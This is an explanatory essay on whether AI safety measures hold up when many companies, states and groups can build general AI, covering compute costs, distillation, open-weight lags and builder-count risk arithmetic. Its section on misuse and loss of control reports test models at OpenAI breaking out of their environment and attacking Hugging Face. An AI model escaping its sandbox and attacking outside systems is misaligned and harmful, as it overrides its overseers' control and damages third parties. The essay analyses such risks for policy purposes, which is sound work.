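# How AI safety measures hold up when many actors can build general intelligence

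## What safety plans assume about who can build general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at or above human level, including planning and acting on its own. Definitions vary in their details. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a policy paper about government-run AI development, uses the term for AI that can compete with humans in every cognitive domain. *Is the cat out of the bag?*, an essay about how the know-how for building AGI spreads, uses it for systems that can act autonomously, develop new technology if they have the resources for research, and in principle maintain or upgrade themselves. A system that met either definition could do a great deal of good, but it could also do serious harm if someone directed it to or its operators could not stop it.

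Most proposals for preventing that harm assign a task to a particular party. For example, a company tests its model before release, or a government limits who may buy advanced chips. These proposals tend to assume that only a few companies and states can build the most capable systems, so dealing with those few is enough. But there may come to be many builders, meaning any company, state, group or person able to train or adapt a general AI system. Some will be unwilling to adopt a given safety measure because of hostility, carelessness, disagreement or competitive pressure.

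### What a builder needs

Today's AI models consist mainly of weights, which are numbers set during training. Computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model performs well on its training data. Running the trained model, called inference, means using the finished weights to compute an output from an input.

Training an AI model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. A cluster of a few chips can then run it. The weights of the top openly available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

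To train a model from scratch, a builder needs computing power ("compute"), algorithms, data and skilled people. Compute is the easiest of these to count. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025. Compute is also the easiest to watch, since a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Barnett adds that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit the best of them into a secret program without anyone noticing. Algorithms are harder to track because knowledge of them spreads through papers and conversations. Someone who has another builder's weights can skip nearly all of this and needs only a few chips and enough skill to run or alter the model.

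### The assumption that builders are few

Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* explicitly defended focusing on a few builders. It supported rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. It argued that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so dangerous new abilities would probably appear first in a few very large models. Regulators could test those models and leave startups alone.

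The link between compute and capability has since loosened. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Even if the link were perfect, a compute threshold would catch a danger only where it first appeared. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover a smaller builder who reached the same ability two years later with less compute.

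Other plans also depend on this assumption. In the most extreme case, the scenario in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, the US government gathers AGI development into a single project under its direct control. Barnett's plan for restraining AI could start with an agreement between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 to slow the growth of AI capabilities in three steps (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

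In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei prefers regulation to voluntary agreement because a law for all US frontier companies would also cover the unwilling ones. It would not cover an unwilling company abroad or a group working from a downloaded model. The article argues that the plan is a way to burden newcomers and protect incumbents, and it criticizes Amodei for leaving out open-source models. Its concern is competition, but the omission matters at least as much for safety.

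Safety plans that assume only a few actors can build general AI can be reasonably defended. There are few such actors at present, and most AI computing power is in a relatively small number of large data centres. Amodei also wants the slowdown because it would allow more time for alignment (making AI systems do what their developers or users intend), and believes that even an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. A plan can be worth having even if the conditions for it will not last, but its advocates should then explain what happens afterwards.

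### Many builders before a safe design

Asya Bergal's *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), a short essay for the research group AI Impacts, considers what happens if the assumption is false from the start. In its main scenario, a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. The phrase "vulnerable world" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined that anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from a battery and two pieces of glass. According to the forum post *Open source LLMs may prove Bostrom's vulnerable world*, civilization would then fall by default, because terrorists, malcontents and the merely curious would blow up most cities even if nearly everyone else behaved well.

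Bergal named several conditions that would make the AGI version likely, without putting a probability on any of them.

One assumption is that safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats this as settled, and warns that developers willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns. The survey counted programs that aimed to build AGI, whether or not they were able to, but it still makes it hard to believe that every future developer will choose the slower, safer approach.

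Another condition is that software, not compute, limits progress. If many actors already have enough chips and only an idea is missing, they all become potential builders as soon as someone discovers it. If chips are the bottleneck, the ability to build spreads only as fast as chips do. McCandlish's remarks about algorithms point towards software as the limit, though McCandlish also called compute an important foundation of AI research, and by Barnett's training figures the frontier is still far beyond a private person's means.

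Bergal's condition about individuals is that the compute available to them grows quickly and that unsafe AGI is a more direct extension of existing techniques than safe AGI is. *Is the cat out of the bag?* describes an extreme case. The crudest conceivable method would imitate evolution by running simple code in a large open-ended environment until general intelligence emerged. Nobody has the compute for this, and almost everyone expects better methods to arrive first, but a few more decades of cheaper computing might put it within reach. Its builder would need less understanding than with any other method, and would also have the least control over the result.

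Finally, Bergal thought the scenario more likely if organisations are bad at keeping software secret, so that nobody can hold a lead for long. Security may be poor, or rivals may even extort information from researchers. Bergal also pointed to the strong habit of publishing openly in machine learning, which companies have reason to keep up because secrecy makes it harder to hire talented people.

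All of this was extrapolated from the field in 2020, when large organisations made most of the advances and smaller teams soon reproduced them with far fewer resources. One commenter on Bergal's essay doubted that the cheap reproductions would continue for many more years. The commenter argued that for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, researchers' time had cost much more than computing, so the original teams had little reason to economise on computing. Once computing bills grew, those teams would economise and leave fewer easy savings for imitators. Even so, a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models, which anyone may download, less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

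A more basic objection in the same discussion was that a few people will be able to build AGI before many can, and one of them probably will. The commenter expected things to get much better or much worse very quickly after that, so the world of many builders would never arrive. The commenter allowed two exceptions. Chips might already be so plentiful, and the techniques so poorly guarded, that many people could build AGI almost as soon as the first few could. Or a ban on AGI research might hold for some time and then fail. The second exception is a problem for supporters of a ban, because chips and knowledge can keep accumulating while the ban lasts. This helps explain why Barnett's plan would track chip production and restrict research as well as limit large training runs.

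### When safe AGI comes first and does not protect

Bergal added a related scenario in which somebody builds safe AGI first, which is all the plan required. Others build unsafe AGI soon afterwards, and the safe system lacks enough of a defensive advantage to prevent the harm.

How likely this is depends on how much a head start helps. Some people expect the first AGI, or the organisation that owns it, to stop rival projects from emerging anywhere. *Is the cat out of the bag?* objects that they are usually vague about how this would happen, and that a great deal could go wrong if stopping rivals took longer than they imagine. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims more modestly that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Even if that is true, these tools may not be enough,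 for example if they arrive too late, as a vaccine against a new virus might.

### Three ways to get a dangerous system

Which measures can stop a builder depends a good deal on how the builder gets a system.

The quickest way for another actor to get general AI is to obtain a copy of an existing model's weights, through theft, a leak, or deliberate release by the developer. The copy has all the abilities of the original, and its new holder can try to remove the safeguards. The developer cannot undo this by deleting the model. As Barnett explains, ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and nobody yet knows how to verify that all of them are gone.

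A builder can also catch up by using the leaders' work. It can train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and it can learn from published papers, conference gossip and employees who change jobs. It still has to train a model, but with much less trial and error, and falling computing costs let it catch up sooner. The leaders can slow this somewhat by publishing less and restricting who uses their systems.

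The remaining possibility is that an actor builds general AI independently, without the leaders' weights or outputs. *Is the cat out of the bag?* argues that this is more feasible than it sounds, because the range of plausible designs is narrowing, competent engineers exist everywhere, and most of them are behind the frontier only because they lack money for compute and the intention to build. On this view, theft only speeds things up. The evidence is partly the author's recollection of having seen a plausible path to general AI by 2021, and the author concedes that a range of designs is not a finished design. But if the argument is even roughly right, there is a hard limit on what a leading company can achieve through its own good conduct, since even perfect security and safeguards on its own model would not affect an independent builder.

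Governments can target these routes separately. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what Amodei wants done to keep China from overtaking the United States and its allies: stronger protection against model theft, measures against unauthorised distillation, and limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Protection against theft targets copying, the distillation measures target catching up, and only the chip limits would hinder a builder who works alone. A group can also combine routes, for example by downloading an open-weight model and then training it further.

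### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person does on purpose with an AI system's help, as when an amateur makes a biological weapon by following a model's advice. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes and that they cannot stop or correct. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports a small-scale example from July 2026, in which models under test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not find out for a week, according to the article. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also lists malicious use separately from malfunctions and possible loss of control (IISD, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*).

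A measure may address misuse but not loss of control, or the reverse. Training a model to refuse to help with weapons hinders amateurs, but it doesn't prevent an attack that the model starts on its own. A model that follows its operator's wishes perfectly poses little danger of escaping control, but it would be an excellent assistant to a terrorist. In Amodei's essay, preventing misuse depends on the safeguards that developers install and test, while preventing loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. A developer unwilling to take these precautions may neglect all of them.

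### Control points and three tests

Every safety measure has to get hold of something in order to work. That something is its control point, and the main measures fall into six groups:

- Chips. Governments restrict sales of advanced chips, track where they are, or cap the compute that anyone may use for training.
- Models. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, watch how customers use it, and guard its weights.
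- Builders' consent. Companies make safety commitments, or obey national laws that require them.
- The targets of attack. Software makers repair flaws before attackers find them, and laboratory suppliers check who is ordering what.
- The balance of strength between AI systems. Defenders use more capable AI, or more of it, against AI that others have built.
- Force. States threaten, sabotage or attack projects that will not stop. Barnett compares the extreme cases to the most drastic efforts to keep countries from getting nuclear weapons.

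Three questions then show how far a measure depends on there being few builders:

1. What must somebody control for the measure to work?
2. What share of builders must comply?
3. What does a single refusal do?

Refusal to slow down is a practical problem. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto recounts that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown in September 2026, and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". The heads of several rival AI companies had endorsed the proposal.

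Barnett's plan for restraining AI requires somebody to control the large clusters of AI chips, wherever they are. Even if most builders comply, the plan can fail if the remaining untracked chips are enough for one dangerous training run. Diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few states that refuse, but a catastrophically dangerous system from any one of them would threaten everybody. By contrast, a hospital that repairs a flaw in its own software has to control only its own computers and doesn't need any builder's agreement. A builder's refusal to cooperate does not reopen the flaw, although a more capable AI system may find another one.

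## How the ability to build general AI spreads

How many actors can build general AI depends mainly on what it costs. The cost of reaching a given level of ability, such as being able to give expert help with a virus, falls every year, while the cost of building the best system in the world rises. This is why new abilities tend to appear in a few places first and in many places later.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

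Training gets cheaper because chips perform more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations to produce an equally good model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the combined effect compute efficiency. In one of their examples, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In another, OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

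If the cost falls by the same factor every year, then

C(t) = C0 / f^t

where C0 is the cost today, f is the factor, and t is the number of years. The time until the cost reaches some lower figure C is ln(C0/C) / ln f. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today and a small company can afford $1 million. The cost has to fall 1,000-fold. Since ln 1,000 is about 6.9 and ln 3 is about 1.1, a threefold fall each year means a wait of about 6.3 years. Faster rates shorten the wait a great deal, as they do for a larger company that can afford a tenth of the original cost:

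| Yearly fall in cost | What the rate describes | Wait from $1 billion to $1 million | Wait from $1 billion to $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | First stage of training, 2012–2023 | 6.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | Overall benchmark scores, adjusted for compute | 3.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | Cheapest model at each level of ability, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |

The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 how quickly the compute needed for pre-training had fallen. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, so the rate leaves out progress in the later stages that turn the model into a useful assistant.

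Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They combined many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one scale, estimated how much a model's score rises with compute alone, and credited the rest of the improvement to better algorithms. The compute estimate used only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, and the result is sensitive to that choice.

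The 60-fold figure comes from an informal analysis of models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of about a dozen levels of benchmark performance, the analyst looked up the least compute that had so far reached it and measured how fast that minimum fell. A weighted average over the levels gave 57-fold a year and the median gave 16-fold, but the rates for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold. The analyst's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

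The rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The highest rate describes followers catching up. Followers already know that the goal is reachable and can train on text that a stronger model wrote, advantages that the first builder doesn't have. Newer models may also have had more practice on the benchmarks. Many of them use extra compute to reason each time they answer, which moves some of the cost from training to running and makes training look cheaper. A builder without access to the leaders' models should probably expect a rate closer to the lower ones.

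All three rates count operations and exclude changes in chip prices. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling in operations per dollar about every two years, or roughly 1.4-fold a year. Combined with threefold progress in algorithms, that makes f about 4.2 and cuts the longest wait in the table from 6.3 years to 4.8.

The cost of running a finished model is separate from the cost of training one, although people often confuse the two. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year across tests of science, mathematics and programming. After allowing for cheaper chips and competition between sellers, they attributed only about threefold a year to better algorithms. An earlier Epoch AI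 analysis found that the price per token (a short piece of text) fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Cheaper running helps people who have a model or can buy access to one, but it does little for a builder who still has to train one.

### Why the biggest spenders stay ahead

Leading models get more expensive to build because their developers spend their savings on larger models. According to Pilz and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010. That is a fourfold increase each year, while operations per dollar grew only 1.4-fold, so the cost of training a leading model would have grown nearly threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up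 from $433 million in 2023. This spending covers experiments and serving customers as well as training, so it is not the price of one model, though a rival would have to pay for experiments too.

Cheaper training doesn't by itself let followers overtake leaders. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of improved compute efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance, for leaders as well as for everyone else.

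In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use an imaginary "Capability X" and three groups of actors to illustrate how AI capabilities spread. Large compute investors, who are trying to advance the frontier, reach Capability X first. Secondary actors, such as companies that train models for their own products, reach it later, and individuals and academic researchers reach it last. By the time the second group has Capability X, the first may have a more dangerous Capability Y. Heim and Pilz call the interval before many others can reproduce a capability the "critical period", which governments can use to prepare.

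The model depends on the simplifying assumptions that each group spends a constant amount, everybody benefits equally from new algorithms and chips, and nobody uses an AI model that somebody else trained. In practice, the leaders have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which widens the gap. They may also gain more from using AI to do AI research, since they can run more copies of better models. But some developers release their models' weights, which lets others skip the expense of training.

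Followers can also catch up when a task has a performance ceiling, a point past which a better model makes no practical difference. For example, computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on the problem now gains a leader almost nothing. Ceilings matter for misuse because a model good enough to guide an amateur through making a virus remains just as useful to the amateur when someone else has a better one. The leaders' advantage then matters only if they can use it for defence.

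### Learning from the leaders

A follower can use what the leaders have already made instead of waiting for costs to fall. The biggest shortcut is to download a model. The follower may then need very little hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Companies change their minds about releasing weights, though. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, and the company later appeared to back away from them. The Chinese company Baidu moved towards open models after its competitor DeepSeek had great success with one.

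Downloading a model gives someone its abilities without teaching them how to make another. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Anyone who downloaded one of these models would still have to work out much of the process to build its successor.

Theft can spread more than a public release does, because a thief might take the weights of an unreleased model, or the code and methods used to train it. Anyone with a few chips can use stolen weights, while stolen training methods are useful mainly to a builder who already has a large cluster. That builder could keep using the methods after the stolen model was out of date.

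In distillation, a follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so the leader's model doesn't have to be released or stolen. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this may let a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute. The reduction can be much larger on a narrow set of problems. About 4 billion tokens of output were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, into smaller models, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

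Larger distilled models keep more of the original model's ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on the MATH mathematics test and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model distilled from it with 32 billion weights scored 94% and 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 84% and 34%. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse on other tasks. Learning to reason in many kinds of situations probably takes trial and error, for which a follower needs its own training environments and compute.

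The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training Kimi K3, an open-weight model it announced in July 2026, on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. K3 did very well on general benchmarks but badly at cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes that test AI systems, compared it with the leading American models. In 41 exercises in exploiting browser flaws, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

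The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain this. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the answers that Moonshot collected would contain few examples of hacking. This is a plausible guess, but outsiders have not seen the training data. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi thought that distillation clearly explained some of K3's gains, but nowhere near all of them. K3 was the largest open model to date, with 2.8 trillion weights, and size alone would account for many of its gains.

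Ideas also spread, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had several imitators within months, some of which used several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

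Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that all this can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A company that learned every secret of a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leaders would keep advancing in the meantime. Large companies also learn from small ones by reading their papers and often by hiring their staff. Distillation mostly helps the follower, but Epoch AI guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it.

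### Is the know-how already widespread?

Oliver Sourbut, who wrote an essay on the spread of AGI know-how, thinks that followers may be able to build general AI with hardly any help from the leaders. One remaining problem is getting an AI system to work coherently on a long task. Sourbut thinks the solution probably combines known components, such as summaries of earlier work, a searchable memory, longer training exercises, and a way to delegate parts of the task. Sourbut adds that experts could foresee the outlines of many recent advances years ahead, but had to find the working details by experiment. If one group builds general AI, others should therefore be able to do the same about as soon as they can spend a comparable amount of money.

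This describes well how quickly well-funded companies copy one another. It is less convincing about everybody else, because much of the expense is in finding the details that make a design work. Epoch AI reports that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can learn from the leaders' published work and imitate their products, spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. The billion-dollar example above covers only a final run, so a builder who had to work out a design alone would pay more than the formula implies.

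Chips are the next obstacle. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. Chinese companies can narrow the gap by renting or smuggling chips, and China may eventually make enough of its own. A private group has fewer options. Sourbut acknowledges that chips could become harder for ordinary buyers to afford if a few companies buy up most of the supply.

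Skill is harder to measure. Pilz and colleagues describe large training runs as a sophisticated engineering challenge, so a buyer with plenty of chips could still end up with a poor model. Salaries suggest that the leading labs get the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But DeepSeek has produced innovations of its own, and Mozilla mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national language model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Organisations far from Silicon Valley can evidently train a language model, although matching the frontier is much harder.

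Others quickly reproduced AlphaFold 2 and o1, which lends some support to Sourbut's argument, though in both cases someone had already shown that the approach worked. Know-how no longer seems to be much of a barrier for a large company or a state with billions to spend, at least once a leader has shown what is possible. A small group would need years of falling costs, or an unexpected development, before it could build general AI independently.

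### A method that needs little compute

A new method could unexpectedly make general AI possible with far less compute. The formula describes a smooth decline, but Pilz and colleagues note that algorithms usually improve in separate jumps. If one discovery cut the compute for general AI 1,000-fold, a $1 billion run would immediately cost $1 million, and all the waiting times in the table would disappear. A law that applied only above a certain amount of training compute might not cover the resulting models.

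Some narrow systems already take very little compute to train. The AlphaFold protein predictor took about 10^20 operations, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could play a crucial part in developing bioweapons. They still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, and nobody has shown that general AI could be trained with as little compute as a protein predictor.

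Epoch AI thinks large companies are more likely than small teams to find a cheap method. Researchers need a lot of compute to test whether an idea still works at scale, and most of the important discoveries behind today's models came from Google and OpenAI. Some methods, including the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, also save proportionately more compute in larger models. Small teams have the most to gain from a cheap method, though, and a failed experiment costs them less than it would cost a company whose training runs are many times larger.

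If a large company found such a method, it could stay ahead by using it on a far bigger cluster than anyone else's. Its lead would not stop a given level of capability from spreading. The method may be simple enough to explain in a short paper or a conversation, and anyone who heard about it could try it on chips they already had.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers can measure part of this spread by the time between the first closed model to reach a given level of performance and the first open-weight model to match it. Recent estimates of this lag range from about two to eight months, depending mostly on the tests used.

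In July 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at cyberattacks. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner exercises to problems for someone with over ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests in simulated computer networks. In one, which had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

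AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so it may have underestimated them slightly. It also had fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test with, and the networks had no active defenders. More importantly, the comparison included no closed models from after February 2026. Two closed models brought unusually large advances in April, and AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match those advances.

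Epoch AI combines scores from different benchmarks into a single index. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's earlier average was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about 7 months for a test in which models had to reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

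Mozilla compared open and closed models by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a person. In data from the evaluator METR, open models reached a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a more recent count by a machine-learning writer, uses a different index and dates. It measures each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on December 1. Several earlier flagship releases were two to six months behind, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

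An open model's lag is shortest at release and grows until another open model arrives. By December 3, the level that K3.1 Pro had reached was 93 days old. A month also does not always represent the same amount of progress. thezvi remarked of Kimi K3 that the lag in months had shrunk, but more was happening in each month. Two systems four months apart in 2026 may differ more in capability than two systems six months apart in 2024.

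### What the lag leaves out

Most of these comparisons count the lag from a closed model's public release. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, a measured lag of four months is really a lag of seven. This matters more if leading companies begin to keep their best systems private, which would also make distillation harder.

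The choice of test can change the answer just as much. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, including two that were not public, and found it about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model appeared to be only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them to make the model look bad.

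Public test scores can overstate a model's ability, because developers can tune the model to well-known tests or the questions can end up in its training data by accident. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level overall with a closed model from December 2025, six months earlier, but it did much worse than another closed model, Opus 4.6, on a programming test that CAISI had written and kept private. *How far behind are open models*, which compared results on public and private benchmarks, suggests that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of this difference could be an artefact, since people who run private tests on open models sometimes use outside hosting services that degrade the models' performance.

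Even a perfect measurement of the lag would not show how many actors can build powerful models. The models at the top of these lists come from a handful of companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon, and everyone else downloads what they release. If those companies stopped publishing weights, the measured lag would start to grow, even though they could still build models as well as before. Likewise, the lag would not shrink if a state trained a powerful model in secret.

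Followers also move quickly partly because they can read the leaders' published research, distill the leaders' models, and see which approaches work. A company that is four months behind with this help might be several years behind without it, and no lag study tests that case. The short lags are good evidence that dangerous abilities will soon reach anyone who can download a model, provided that somebody keeps releasing such models, but much weaker evidence that many actors could build general AI on their own.

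## Why the number of builders changes the risk

Every new builder is another chance for something to go wrong, whether it trains its own model or downloads somebody else's. Suppose each of N builders has the same probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, and one builder's luck has no bearing on another's. Each builder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, so all of them do with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

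P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A risk that seems tolerable for one company can be intolerable when hundreds of builders take it. If each builder independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9% with 5 builders, 39.5% with 50 and 99.3% with 500. The chance also grows over time. If five builders each run a 1% risk every year for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is again 39.5%. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure.

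### When builders differ or share their mistakes

The formula treats builders as identical, independent and equally able to cause a global disaster, and real builders are none of these things.

Differences between builders can matter more than their number. Suppose five careful builders each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and one careless builder has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is 10.4%, nearly all of it from the careless builder. With fifty careful builders, it would be only 4.9%. A larger group is more dangerous partly because it is more likely to include somebody careless.

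Many failures would also stay local. If only one in ten spread to the rest of the world, p falls from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of a global disaster is then 4.9% with 50 builders and 39.4% with 500. Containing most failures therefore allows more builders for the same level of risk, but the risk still rises as their number grows.

Shared methods change the result in a less obvious way. The table below holds each builder's total risk at about 1% and varies how much of it comes from a flaw in a method they all use.

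| Source of the risk | 5 builders | 50 builders | 500 builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each builder's own mistakes | 4.9% | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| Half own mistakes, half a shared flaw | 3.0% | 22.6% | 91.9% |
| A shared flaw only | 1% | 1% | 1% |

When all builders share a method, a failure is less likely in any given year. But a failure would affect all of them at once, so no unaffected builder could help.

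Five hundred people who download the same model all get the same hidden flaws, whereas independently built models may have different ones. For copies, the risk of loss of control is therefore nearer the bottom of the table, although a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances has more chances to appear when more people run the model. Misuse depends on people's motives, which vary even among those using the same model, so the top row is closer to the truth for that risk.

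Even separately trained models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, perhaps because their developers use overlapping data and similar training methods.

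Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that these measurements depend on how much agreement an analyst expects from independent models, and that the excess agreement can almost disappear under a different baseline. Two models might agree because one wrong answer is unusually plausible. The reason hardly matters for safety, since a second model that makes the same mistake is no use as a backup. A bigger limitation is that mistakes in exams and forecasts may be a poor guide to the rare failures that would cause a disaster.

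### The most optimistic builder decides

More builders can mean more harm even if all of them are careful and mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can act alone, for example by publishing dangerous research. Each member wants to act only if the action would do good overall, but has an imperfect estimate of its value. Whoever has the highest estimate goes ahead, and the highest estimate is the one most likely to be too high. They named this the unilateralist's curse after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

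Suppose several companies are each deciding whether to release a model's weights, and the release would be harmful, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each company's estimate is the true value plus an independent random error, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A company releases the weights if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1 and has a probability of about 16%. With N companies, the chance that at least one releases them is 1 − 0.841^N, which is 58% for 5 companies and 82% for 10. The average estimate stays close to −1 however many companies there are, but the highest estimate averages about +0.16 among 5 companies and +0.54 among 10.

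This calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Companies that read the same research will tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure for ten would probably be below 82%. On the other hand, Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think an initiative is a bad idea may never acquire the means to carry it out. So those able to build general AI may be more optimistic about it than experts in general.

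The simplest remedy is for all the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before acting. This requires them to know who the others are and to talk without spreading the dangerous information, and they may still disagree afterwards.

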